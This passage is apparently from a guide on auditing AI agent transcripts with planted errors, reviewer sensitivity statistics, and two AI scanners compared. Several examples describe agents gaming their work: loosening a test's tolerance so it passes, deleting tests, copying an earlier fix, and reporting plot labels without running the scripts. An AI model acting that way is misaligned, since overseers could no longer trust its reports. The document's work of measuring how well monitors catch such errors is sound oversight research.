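#### Scoring and revealing them

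Before the review starts, the auditor has to define what counts as a catch. A reviewer may flag the altered invoice run because the agent's closing message is too long, and never mention the tolerance. If someone checks every flag in the audit, they should also check the flags on planted errors, without knowing which ones those are. An error then counts as caught if the reviewer flags it and the checker upholds the flag, so the planted errors measure the sensitivity of the whole procedure.

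Once the checking is finished, the auditor removes the planted trajectories from both the error count and the sample size. Suppose a batch contains 150 trajectories, 20 of them planted, and the procedure confirms 18 errors, 16 of them planted. The audit has then found two errors in 130 trajectories, a rate of 1.5%. If the auditor forgot to remove the planted trajectories, the reported rate would be 12%.

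Airports reveal a fake threat immediately so that nobody evacuates the terminal because of it. Errors in trajectories are rarely that urgent, and revealing planted errors early would teach the reviewer what the remaining ones look like. The auditor can wait until the batch is finished, as long as everyone is told before they switch off the agent or write to a customer because of a planted error. If a flag looks urgent, the person with the list of planted errors can say whether it concerns one of them.

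The reviewer should eventually learn the results, because the feedback may help them improve, but each planted error they have seen should then be retired. Over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught a growing share of the fakes. The data could not show whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images, of which the airport replaced at least 10% a year.

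### Fifty people and 42 altered solutions

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) carried out most of these steps with human reviewers to find out which way of laying out a model's reasoning makes it easiest to check. The reviewers checked GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and questions that require facts from several texts. The solutions averaged about four reasoning steps, which is much shorter than a trajectory.

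The sound solutions came from a set of 140 problems, each of which the model solved in six layouts. Only the 27 problems it answered correctly in all six were kept. These were probably easier than average. A right answer also doesn't prove that every step was right, so a few of the supposedly sound solutions may have contained natural errors.

Lim and colleagues then took nine of the problems and made 42 altered solutions, each checked by hand and containing one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. They altered all six layouts for the arithmetic and logic problems, but only two for the questions about texts, because those two let them change a fact without also changing the source text. An auditor may likewise be tempted to leave out errors that are awkward to plant, even if the agent makes them often.

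The reviewers were 50 people recruited in university classes. Each saw one of the nine problems in all six layouts, in random order, with some solutions altered and others not. One layout contained three separately sampled solutions, so each person judged eight in total. For each solution they could answer that there was no error, name the step that was wrong, or say that they couldn't determine it. Lim and colleagues treated both of the last two answers as flags. The results were as follows:

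| Layout | Altered solutions flagged | Right step, among those who named one | False alarms on unaltered solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| Several sampled solutions | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| Series of smaller problems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
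| General template, then solution | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |
| All | 163 of 173 | 109 of 153 | 32 of 227 |

People flagged 94% of the altered solutions, which would be an excellent sensitivity for an audit, but they named the right step in only 109 of the 173 cases (63%). When Lim and colleagues also asked for the kind of error, people got both right in 43 cases (25%).

Each of these percentages is a sensitivity under a different definition of a catch. To rule out a 5% error rate with 95% confidence, an auditor would need 63 trajectories under the loosest definition, 94 if the reviewer has to name the right step, and 240 if the reviewer also has to name the kind of error. The middle definition seems best for most audits, because a checker who knows which step is wrong can usually work out the problem, but one who knows only that a 140,000-token trajectory contains an error may not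 find it.

The loosest definition also counts lucky guesses as detections. People flagged 14% of the unaltered solutions, so some of their flags on altered ones were probably unrelated to the planted error.

Even 63% may overestimate the share of errors that reviewers catch in real audits. About 43% of the solutions contained a planted error, and each person saw eight solutions to the same problem, so they could compare them. Reviewers of agent trajectories usually have neither advantage, so the study is more useful for its method than for its estimate.

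Lim and colleagues also show that the miss rate depends on how the record is presented. People who named a step were right 95% of the time with the plain step-by-step layout and 52% of the time with the template, a gap too large to be chance alone. They also conclude that the layouts people liked best led to more false alarms, but this is less certain because the favourite layout produced five false alarms and plain reasoning two, out of 26 each. If an auditor plants errors in neatly formatted trajectories but the reviewer normally reads raw logs, the estimated miss rate will be for the wrong task.

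### How much 20 planted errors can show

If the reviewer catches *k* of *K* planted errors, the estimate of *s* is *k*/*K*, so catching 16 of 20 gives 80%. The usual approximation for the margin, with *s* and *K* in place of *p* and *n*, gives 17.5 percentage points. But when the reviewer catches all 20, the approximation gives a margin of zero, even though 20 successes don't prove that the reviewer never misses an error.

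An exact interval avoids this. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 56% to 94%. At the lower limit, a reviewer would catch 16 or more of the 20 only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit, a reviewer would catch 16 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

A reviewer with sensitivity *s* catches all 20 planted errors with probability *s*^20, which is 5% when *s* is 0.86. A perfect score on 20 planted errors therefore shows only that the sensitivity is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is at least 95% requires a perfect score on 59. This is the same number as in the audit, because showing that a reviewer misses fewer than 5% of errors is the same problem as showing that an agent makes errors in fewer than 5% of runs.

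Mohl and colleagues recommend using about 100 confirmed violations to measure a scanner's sensitivity, and they state that this gives a margin of 8.5% when the true sensitivity is 85%. The usual normal approximation gives a margin of 7 percentage points. The exact interval for 85 out of 100 runs from 76.5% to 91.4%, and its lower limit is 8.5 points below the estimate, which matches their figure.

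Mohl and colleagues point out that if 10% of transcripts contain a violation, people have to screen about 1,000 to collect 100 natural errors. At 5%, they would have to screen about 2,000. An auditor can plant 100 errors without screening any transcripts, but it then matters whether planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones.

All of these intervals assume that each planted error is a separate test, but twenty copies of the same loosened comparison are closer to a single test. The study by Lim and colleagues has a similar limitation. Its 163 flags out of 173 would give an interval from about 90% to 97% if the judgements were independent, but they came from 50 people and only nine problems, so the real uncertainty is greater.

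#### Comparing reviewers

Telling good reviewers from bad ones takes many more planted errors. If one person catches 16 of 20 and another catches 19, the intervals for their catch rates are 56% to 94% and 75% to nearly 100%, so the second may be no better.

Buser and colleagues measured this with a reliability score, which is the share of the variation in screeners' catch rates that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. In the first half-year, each screener had to see 93 fakes for the score to reach 0.7, a common minimum for a first impression. They recommend at least 0.8, which required 159 fakes, when the result has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. A score of 0.9 required 357.

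By the last half-year, 189 fakes were needed just to reach 0.7. This was because screeners were catching so many of the fakes that they differed little from one another, not because the measurements had become less precise. Hofer and Schwaninger had found the same problem with an easy set of images for hand luggage. An auditor can learn little about which reviewer is better from planted errors that nearly everyone catches. But if the auditor replaces them with harder ones, the average catch rate no longer estimates *s* for ordinary errors. An auditor who wants both to compare reviewers and to estimate *s* for ordinary errors needs two sets of planted errors.

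### Carrying the uncertainty into the sample

With an estimated sensitivity of 80%, the earlier formula gives a sample size of 74 trajectories to rule out an error rate of 5%. But if the reviewer's true sensitivity is 56%, the low end of the interval, an audit of that size would have a 12% chance, rather than 5%, of finding no errors at that error rate.

To guard against this, the auditor can split the 5% risk equally between two ways the audit could go wrong. The first is that the reviewer's true detection rate is below the lower limit chosen from the planted-error results. The second is that the audit finds nothing even though 5% of trajectories are faulty.

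For 16 catches out of 20, the lower limit at 2.5% risk is 0.56. The product *ps* is then 0.05 × 0.56, or about 0.028, and the auditor needs

*n* = ln(0.025) / ln(1 − 0.028)

With the unrounded limit of 0.5634, the result is 129.1, so the auditor has to read 130 trajectories instead of 74. Even if the reviewer caught all 20 planted errors, the auditor would have to read 87 trajectories, compared with 59 if the auditor knew the reviewer was perfect.

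The equal division is only a convenience. If the auditor allows 1% for the estimate of *s* and 4% for the sample, the lower limit drops to 0.52 but the number of trajectories falls to 122. The auditor has to choose the division before seeing the results, because trying several and keeping the one that needs the fewest trajectories would raise the risk above 5%.

#### Averaging over the uncertainty

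The auditor can also allow for the uncertainty by averaging the risk over the reviewer's plausible sensitivities. This always requires more reading than using the average sensitivity, at least before rounding to whole trajectories.

Suppose the auditor thinks the sensitivity is either 60% or 100%, with equal probability. Using the average of 80%, the auditor would choose 74 trajectories and calculate a risk of 4.9%. But the risk after 74 trajectories is 10.5% if the sensitivity is 60%, and 2.2% if it is 100%. The average of these two risks is 6.4%, and the auditor would need 82 trajectories to bring it down to 5%.

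This happens because the curve (1 − *ps*)^*n* is convex. It falls steeply when *s* is low and flattens as *s* rises, so a reviewer who is 20 points worse than expected adds more risk than a reviewer who is 20 points better removes. This is a case of Jensen's inequality.

Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors. If the auditor started by considering every sensitivity from 0 to 100% equally likely, the average estimate after this test is 77%. Using this average requires 77 trajectories, and averaging the risk over the possible sensitivities requires 78.

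The larger plan needs 130 trajectories instead of 78 because it keeps the risk of the whole procedure, from planting to reading, at or below 5% for every possible sensitivity. With 78, the risk is 5% on average over the plausible sensitivities, but well above that if the reviewer is one of the poorer ones. An auditor who began with a lower opinion of the reviewer would not accept the 78, but would have no such reason to reject the 130, which doesn't depend on prior beliefs about the reviewer.

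### Planting more or reading more

Both planting and reading take time, and an auditor can save some of one by doing more of the other. The following table assumes that the reviewer catches 80% of the planted errors and that the auditor divides the 5% risk equally:

| Errors planted | Caught | Lower limit for *s* | Ordinary trajectories to read | Total to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 44% | 165 | 175 |
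| 20 | 16 | 56% | 130 | 150 |
| 50 | 40 | 66% | 110 | 160 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% | 103 | 203 |
| 200 | 160 | 74% | 99 | 299 |

For a single audit with a 5% limit, the total reading is lowest at around 20 to 30 planted errors. Going from 10 to 20 planted errors reduces the number of ordinary trajectories to read by 35, but going from 100 to 200 reduces it by only 4. That number never falls below 74, which is what a reviewer with a known sensitivity of 80% would need. These totals count only the reading. Making a convincing planted error takes longer than reading one, so the best number for a single audit may be lower.

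Planting more errors saves more reading when the limit is stricter. To rule out an error rate of 1%, the auditor has to read 653 ordinary trajectories after planting 20 errors, or 520 after planting 100. The extra 80 planted errors mean the auditor reads 133 fewer ordinary trajectories, compared with 27 fewer at the 5% limit.

Planting more errors can reduce the total amount of review when several audits use the same estimate. Over ten audits with a 5% limit, an auditor who plants 20 errors at the start has to review 1,320 trajectories in total. Planting 50 reduces this to 1,150, and planting 100 reduces it to 1,130. However, if the lower limit for *s* is wrong, it is wrong in all ten audits.

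The auditor could instead plant 20 errors in every audit and combine the results, for a total of 100 after five audits. That works only if the reviewer's sensitivity stays the same. Human reviewers gain experience, and the screeners' catch rates rose over the years. An AI reviewer's sensitivity can change suddenly when its developer updates the model, and the auditor then has to start again with new planted errors.

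## Whether planted errors are as hard to find as real ones

Suppose a reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted errors, and the auditor then uses 80% as the reviewer's sensitivity in an audit. That step relies on four premises:

1. The reviewer catches about 80% of planted errors.
2. Planted errors are as hard to find as the agent's own.
3. The reviewer reads the audit sample in the same way as the trajectories with planted errors.
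4. The trajectories in the audit resemble the ones in which the auditor planted errors.

Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of how often a reviewer catches planted errors, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer catches natural errors at the same rate. If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 71% to 87%. With 8,000 catches out of 10,000, the interval would narrow to about one percentage point either side of 80%, but the same reviewer might still catch only 40% of natural errors.

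### Artificial cases that were too easy

Mohl and colleagues made some artificial violations that were hard to see, because agents with access to the correct solution often ignored it. In other versions, they told the agent to say that it recognised the task and knew the answer, or to search the web for a solution and summarise what it found. The scanners flagged almost all of these cases, but the researchers describe them as much less realistic. On the development set, the two scanners caught only 53% and 47% of the natural cases in which an agent had access to the answer.

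The natural cases stand out less. One coding agent searched a project's history, found a person's earlier fix for the bug, and copied it along with its comments. Another was supposed to run three scripts and report the labels on the final plot, but it took the labels from the plotting code without running anything. Agents routinely open old changes and scripts, so to catch these cases a reviewer has to notice what the file contained and what the agent did with it.

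An auditor who had tested the better scanner only on the announced cases might have assumed a sensitivity near 100% and planned to read about 60 trajectories to rule out an error rate of 5%. At a sensitivity of 53%, the auditor would need to read 112. The comparison is rough because Mohl and colleagues give no exact figure for the announced cases and adjusted the scanners' prompts using both kinds of case.

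The same thing can happen when an auditor plants an error by hand. If the auditor adds a line of reasoning in which the invoice agent decides to loosen the test "so that it passes", the reviewer only has to read that line, but would have to work out the reason if the agent changed the tolerance without comment.

### What software testers found

Software testers have long used artificial faults to judge a set of tests. In mutation testing, a tool makes a small change to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". The changed program is called a mutant, and the tests detect it if at least one fails. Testers need to know whether tests that detect mutants also detect real faults.

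Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants were similar to real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. If the same were true of trajectories, planting errors would underestimate reviewers' sensitivity. An auditor who measured a sensitivity of 40% when the true figure was 80% would read 149 trajectories instead of 74, which wastes time but doesn't weaken the conclusion.

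Artificial faults can also be too easy to find. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) rejected the default faults in a standard repository because their average detection rate was 60%, which suggested that they were too trivial to challenge the tests. The study used mutants instead, after removing duplicates and those that behaved identically to the original program. Auditors should likewise discard planted errors that have no important effect.

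The best-known evidence that mutants can substitute for real faults is a 2014 study of 357 real faults in five open-source programs, which Just (2024) later discussed in a conference talk, *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* Tests that detected more mutants also detected more real faults, even after allowing for how much of the code the tests ran. But larger sets of tests tend to find more of both, and *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites later work in which the correlation was weak once researchers allowed for the number of tests.

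*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) studied tests written by language models. Among sets of tests from the same model, those that detected more mutants (planted bugs) were only slightly more likely to detect real bugs. The correlation between models was much stronger, at about 0.70 for sets of three tests. It fell to 0.35 when the mutation score was normalised, and that weaker correlation could be due to chance. If planted errors in agent trajectories behave similarly, they may be more useful for choosing between two models as reviewers than for comparing two prompts for the same model.

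Even a perfect correlation would not justify using the planted-error rate as *s*. Suppose three reviewers catch 80%, 60% and 40% of planted errors, and 40%, 30% and 20% of natural ones. The planted-error rates give the correct ranking, but each is twice the reviewer's rate on natural errors. An auditor could use them to choose the best reviewer, but would need accurate sensitivity estimates to choose a sample size.

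Artificial faults also differ from real ones in kind and location. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that the usual mutations may include too many simple arithmetic and logical bugs and too few faults in algorithms. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) suggests that mutants may be spread more evenly through a program than real faults. Someone planting errors in trajectories will also be tempted to favor simple ones, because changing a total is much easier than planting a misunderstanding of the task that affects the next 200 steps.

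### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that began this line of research. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers too, so experience doesn't remove it.

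Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not reliably change. Psychologists call that ability "sensitivity", but it differs from an audit's *s*, which falls whenever a reviewer becomes more reluctant to flag.

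For example, in the standard model of such decisions, a reviewer with a fixed ability to tell good trajectories from bad might miss 7% of errors and raise false alarms on 15% of sound trajectories. If the same reviewer demands more evidence before flagging, the miss rate could rise to 30% while the false-alarm rate falls to 2%. A planting exercise that makes errors common can therefore give wrong estimates of both specificity and sensitivity.

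The average shift of 1.8 is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data that Caruso and colleagues needed. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. This is another reason to withhold the results on planted errors until the reviewer has finished the batch.

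#### Planting can improve the reviewer

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets change how people search. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 displays that all contained a T, and told the students after each of those whether they had found it, the students found more of the Ts in the other 250.

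In another experiment the students had to find either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested why. The students looked first at items that resembled the planted target they had seen most often, but they did not inspect more items.

Planting errors in an audit may therefore make the reviewer better at finding natural errors of the same kind. If so, the higher sensitivity is real for that audit. The estimate is too high when the auditor applies it to an audit without planted errors, or to kinds of error that nobody planted. For example, a reviewer who has just seen ten loosened tests may be no more alert to an unauthorised upload.

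If a reviewer misses 7% of errors in a test full of planted ones, an auditor will calculate that 63 trajectories are enough to rule out a 5% error rate. If the miss rate rises to 30% in the real audit, the chance of finding no errors at that 5% error rate is 10.6% instead of 5%.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to trajectories, because people looked at each display for only a few seconds, while a trajectory can take hours to read. Boredom may matter more in the longer task. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 members of the public and attributed most missed rare targets to lapses of attention. Such lapses seem at least as likely hundreds of pages into a command log.

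### AI reviewers and edited records

An AI reviewer might react to signs of editing, such as a sentence of reasoning in a different style from the rest. None of these studies measures how often this happens, but AI reviewers sometimes react to the form of a record. In a customer-service benchmark that Mohl and colleagues used, a simulated customer told the agent which order contained a tablet. The GPT-5.4 scanner treated this ordinary conversation as a leaked answer and gave it the highest severity score. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the same prompt, found nothing wrong.

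An auditor can test whether a reviewer reacts to the editing itself by making harmless edits to sound trajectories, such as rewording some reasoning or inserting an unnecessary but permitted step. Suppose the reviewer flags 4% of untouched sound trajectories but 30% of those with harmless edits. If the same reviewer flags 80% of planted errors, some of those flags are probably reactions to the editing. If the reactions to the error and to the editing are independent, the reviewer recognises only about 71% of the errors. The reviewer then fails to react to the error 29% of the time and to the editing 70% of the time, so both failures occur together in about 20% of cases, which matches the 20% of planted errors left unflagged.

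Counting a catch only when the reviewer names the planted error removes most of this problem. Some of it remains because a reviewer that finds one suspicious sentence may read the rest more carefully.

### When the agent is different

Even realistic planted errors can give the wrong sensitivity if the audited agent produces different trajectories. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive a formula for the resulting bias. Their theorem covers agents' success rates as scored by an AI judge and adjusted by the Rogan-Gladen correction, using judge error rates measured elsewhere. The same formula holds for agents' error rates if success and failure are swapped, so *s* and *t* can keep their meanings here.

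Let *s*₀ and *t*₀ be the sensitivity and specificity that the auditor measured, and *s*₁ and *t*₁ the reviewer's true values for the audited agent. If nobody checks the flags, the corrected estimate of the error rate *p* approaches a value that is wrong by

(*p*(*s*₁ − *s*₀) + (1 − *p*)(*t*₀ − *t*₁)) / (*s*₀ + *t*₀ − 1)

The first part of the numerator comes from faulty trajectories. If the reviewer catches fewer of them than expected, the estimate is too low. The second part comes from sound trajectories, where more false alarms than expected make the estimate too high. The denominator is less than 1 for any imperfect reviewer who does better than chance, so dividing by it magnifies both errors.

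Suppose the auditor measured a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%, but the reviewer catches only 40% of the audited agent's errors. If 10% of the agent's trajectories are faulty and the specificity is unchanged, the bias is 0.10 × (−0.40) / 0.76, or −5.3 percentage points, so the auditor would estimate an error rate of 4.7% instead of 10%. If the specificity had also fallen, to 92%, the extra false alarms would add 4.7 points and bring the estimate to 9.5%, which is close to the true rate only because the two biases nearly cancel.

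If somebody checks every flag, the second part disappears and the estimate is *p* × *s*₁ / *s*₀. In this example it is 5%, half the true rate.

The theorem assumes that the judge's verdict depends on the trajectory and on whether the agent succeeded, but not on which agent produced it. Bias can still arise because agents produce different mixtures of trajectories. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors in short trajectories and 30% in long ones. If five sixths of the planted errors are in short trajectories, the measured sensitivity is 80%. If only one sixth of the new agent's errors are in short trajectories, the true sensitivity for that agent is 40%. The mixture would not matter if the reviewer did equally well on short and long trajectories. Ameur and colleagues express this bias as a covariance between how much more common each type of trajectory is with the new agent and how accurate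 the judge is on that type.

Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, the benchmark of web agents, as a warning sign. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. In an audit for errors, this would be a fall in specificity, because the judges were faulting runs that had succeeded. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, and they don't claim that length alone caused the drop.

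The researchers' own benchmark is semi-synthetic and compares four agents. The reused correction was wrong by as much as 24.5 percentage points for one agent and never ranked all four correctly in 250 repetitions, even with the exact error rates for the original trajectories. When the researchers used expert labels for a random sample of each agent's own runs, the largest bias was below 0.3 percentage points. The size of these errors depends on how the researchers constructed the agents, so real agents may differ less or more.

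An auditor could measure the reviewer separately for each type of trajectory, but this takes a lot of data. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 types, defined by length, task and use of tools, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures for each. The types that met this requirement covered 21% of the new agent's trajectories with 600 labels and 80% with 4,800. It is usually simpler to plant errors in recent trajectories from the agent about to be audited, and to repeat this when the agent or its tasks change.

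### Making planted errors more realistic

Auditors can copy natural errors already found by others. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* did this for three programs, including the Linux kernel, using faults from bug-tracking systems. The drawback is that this takes work. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites an attempt to reproduce known faults in deep-learning programs, which succeeded for only 52% of the faults.

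Known errors are also easier to find than average, because they have already been found once. If the planted errors are all based on errors found in earlier reviews, they will resemble the ones that reviewers already catch. Customer complaints and failed payments are a better source, because they can reveal errors that every reviewer missed.

Another option is to plant errors of several degrees of difficulty and weight the results. Suppose an auditor plants 20 obvious errors, 20 moderate ones and 20 subtle ones, and the reviewer catches 19, 15 and 8. If the auditor believes that 20% of the agent's errors are obvious, 30% moderate and 50% subtle, the estimates are as follows:

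| How the auditor chooses *s* | Sensitivity | Trajectories to rule out 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All planted errors counted equally | 70% | 85 |
| Weighted by the expected mixture | 61.5% | 96 |
| Subtle errors only | 40% | 149 |

The weights depend on the auditor's knowledge of the agent's errors, which comes from the same reviews that miss the subtle ones. Using the lowest of the three sensitivities avoids the need for weights but requires the most reading, and more still if the auditor allows for the small number of subtle errors planted. With 8 of 20 caught, the sensitivity could be as low as 19%, and the cautious calculation that divides the 5% risk equally requires more than 380 trajectories. Even that sample may be too small if the agent makes errors that are harder to find than any the auditor planted.

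Planting only a few errors in each audit keeps the reviewer's expectations closer to normal. But at two per monthly audit, planting 20 takes ten months, and the agent may have changed several times by then.

### Measuring sensitivity on natural errors

The most direct check is to find natural errors and see how many the reviewer caught. A person has to read trajectories the reviewer passed as well as those the reviewer flagged, because all the missed errors are in the passed ones.

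At a 10% error rate, a random sample needs about 1,000 trajectories to yield 100 errors. Mohl and colleagues reduced the amount of reading by selecting similar numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts, then weighted each one by the inverse of its chance of selection.

Suppose a reviewer flags 100 of 1,000 trajectories. A person reads 50 of the flagged ones and finds 30 errors, then reads 90 of the 900 unflagged ones and finds 3. Each flagged trajectory had a one in two chance of selection, so the 30 errors represent 60. Each unflagged one had a one in ten chance, so the 3 errors represent 30. The reviewer's estimated sensitivity is 60 out of 90, or 67%. Without this weighting, it would be 30 out of 33, or 91%.

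This takes 140 readings instead of 1,000, but the estimate depends heavily on those three missed errors. The 95% interval for 3 out of 90 runs from 0.7% to 9.4%, so the 900 unflagged trajectories could contain from 6 to 85 errors. This uncertainty alone puts the sensitivity between about 41% and 91%. Mohl and colleagues had the same difficulty. Even for the most common flaw, they confirmed only 62 violations after reading 333 of 1,081 transcripts, short of the 100 they had aimed for. The estimate would also leave out any errors that the people reading missed too.

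Even a small sample of natural errors is useful as a check on planted ones. If a reviewer catches 80% of planted errors but only 12 of 30 randomly collected natural ones, the 95% confidence interval for the reviewer's sensitivity to natural errors is 23% to 59%. Thirty errors are too few to estimate that sensitivity precisely, but enough to show that it is below 80%.

### What this does to a 5% limit

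Suppose the auditor had already used the 80% figure, read 74 trajectories and found no errors. The report says that the error rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. With the 40% sensitivity estimated from natural errors, the upper limit is

(1 − 0.05^(1/74)) / 0.4 = 9.9%

so the audit rules out only error rates above about 10%. If the true rate were 5%, an audit of this size would find nothing 22% of the time instead of 5%. The 40% is uncertain too, and if the sensitivity were really 23%, the limit would be about 17%.

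If the 40% figure is right, the auditor can restore the original claim by reading another 75 trajectories, for a total of 149, as long as the reviewer finds no errors in those either.

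## When a second reviewer helps

The reviewer who catches 40% of natural errors needs another 75 clean trajectories to rule out an error rate of 5%. If a second, equally good reviewer rereads the original 74 instead, the chance of finding no errors at that error rate falls only from 22% to 9%.

The 9% figure depends on the assumption that the two reviewers' misses are independent, meaning that knowing one reviewer missed an error doesn't change the chance that the other did. Under this assumption, if each has a miss rate of *m*, both miss a given error with probability *m*². If the errors that one reviewer misses are also harder for the other, both miss the same error with probability greater than *m*², and a second review catches fewer of the errors that the first missed.

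### Rereading or reading something new

With independent misses, two readings catch an error with probability

1 − *m*² = (1 − *m*)(1 + *m*) = *s*(1 + *m*)

The second reading therefore multiplies sensitivity by 1 + *m*, which is less than 2, but it doubles the work. The same effort spent on fresh trajectories doubles the number of chances to find an error. To rule out an error rate of 5% with 95% confidence, an auditor needs:

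| Sensitivity of each reviewer | Trajectories if read once | Trajectories if read twice | Total readings if read twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74 | 61 | 122 |
| 50% | 119 | 79 | 158 |
| 20% | 299 | 165 | 330 |

Rereading a trajectory is less likely to find an error than reading a new one, because a trajectory that has already passed one review is less likely to be faulty. If 5% of trajectories are faulty and the reviewer misses half of them, only 2.6% of those that pass are faulty. The disadvantage is smallest for poor reviewers, because their first reading catches few of the errors.

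### When rereading pays

Once a reviewer has read every trajectory, only rereading can further reduce the chance of missing errors. In the earlier batch of 200 trajectories with two faulty ones, a reviewer who misses half of all errors had a 25% chance of missing both in a full reading. A second full reading reduces this to 6% if its misses are independent of the first's. The auditor who was 69% sure after the first clean reading that the batch contained the two faulty trajectories would be 36% sure after a second clean reading.

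The auditor should read every trajectory once before reading any a second time, though. If there is time for 200 readings, reading 100 of the trajectories twice leaves a 39% chance of finding nothing, compared with 25% for reading all 200 once.

Rereading can also pay when each trajectory is expensive to obtain or prepare. The auditor may have to pay for the agent's run, or rebuild the files and software it used so that a reviewer can inspect them. When errors are rare, reading each trajectory twice is cheaper if

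*m* > reading cost / (set-up cost + reading cost)

If set-up takes three hours and reading takes one, the threshold is a miss rate of 25%. With a reviewer who misses half of all errors, 119 single readings take 476 hours, while 79 double readings take 395. With a reviewer who misses 20%, single readings take slightly less time, at 296 hours against 305. Work that each reviewer has to repeat, such as learning what the task was, counts as reading rather than set-up.

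A second reviewer with different blind spots can find errors that the first would keep missing. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of deleted tests and 10% of loosened comparisons, and another does the reverse. If the agent only loosens comparisons, and does so in 5% of trajectories, the first reviewer has a 55% chance of finding nothing in 119 trajectories. If the two reviewers divide the 119 between them, the chance is just under 5%, whichever of the two errors the agent makes.

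They could also both read the same trajectories. Together they catch 91% of either kind of error, so they would need 65 trajectories, or 130 readings, which is slightly more work than dividing 119 trajectories between them. So in a large population, even a second reviewer with complementary strengths is most useful reading trajectories the first has not read. The main reason to have both read some of the same ones is to find out how much they miss.

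### Why reviewers miss the same errors

Reviewers can tend to miss the same errors even if they never confer, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose that half of an agent's errors are obvious, and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are subtle, and each reviewer misses 90%. Each reviewer then misses 50% of all errors. Both reviewers miss an obvious error 1% of the time and a subtle one 81% of the time, so they both miss 41% of all errors, rather than the 25% that *m*² gives.

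For two equally good reviewers like these, the chance that both miss an error is *m*² plus the variance of the miss rate across errors. Here the variance is 0.16, so two readings catch 59% of errors. The auditor needs 101 trajectories read twice, or 202 readings, to match 119 trajectories read once.

Mohl and colleagues provide a test of independence, because they ran two AI scanners on the same trajectories and calculated what the pair caught when a flag from either one counted. The two scanners caught an estimated 70% and 42% of leaked answers. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.30 × 0.58, or 17%, so together they would catch 83%. In fact they caught 75%. The full results on the held-out benchmarks were as follows:

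| Kind of flaw | Both scanners, if independent | Both scanners, as estimated (95% interval) | Confirmed cases GPT-5.4 caught | Confirmed cases either caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent had access to the answer | 83% | 75% (63–88) | 52 of 62 | 53 of 62 |
| Answer format was unclear | 59% | 61% (40–89) | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Answer could be guessed | 96% | 93% (79–100) | 18 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
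| Tools were broken | 78% | 78% (45–100) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

(The paper lists nine broken-tool cases as missed by the pair, but its other counts leave room for only one.)

On leaked answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 31 of the 52 cases that GPT-5.4 had caught, but only one of the ten that GPT-5.4 had missed. For the other flaws, the gap between the two percentages is small or absent. All four intervals include the value expected under independence, so these estimates alone can't show whether the two reviewers' misses are independent. Small gaps may also come from the weighting. For broken tools, Sonnet 4.6 caught no cases that GPT-5.4 had missed, but the estimated sensitivity rose from 74% to 78%.

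The development set gives clearer evidence, because its graders had not seen the scanners' output and its results needed no weighting. Of the 32 cases in which the agent had access to the answer, GPT-5.4 caught 17 and Sonnet 4.6 caught 15, but together they caught only 20 (62%). Both missed the other 12. If their misses were independent, we would expect them to catch 75% together and both miss about eight cases. With independent misses and unrelated cases, this much overlap would occur only about 0.5% of the time.

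#### What a second scanner costs

For leaked answers, adding Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-5.4 reduces the sample needed for a 5% limit from 85 trajectories to 79, but nearly doubles the number of scans. It also raises the number of false alarms people have to check in an error-free sample from about 14 to 16. The pair helps more with unclear answer formats. With the pair, an auditor would need 97 trajectories instead of the 132 needed with Sonnet 4.6 alone, and would have about 13 false alarms to check instead of 15.

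Requiring the scanners to agree lowers sensitivity instead. Mohl and colleagues also averaged the two severity scores and rounded down, which raised specificity for leaked answers to 96% but reduced sensitivity to 39%, below that of either scanner alone. An auditor who already has people checking the flags has little reason to give up sensitivity for fewer false positives.

#### Asking the same model again

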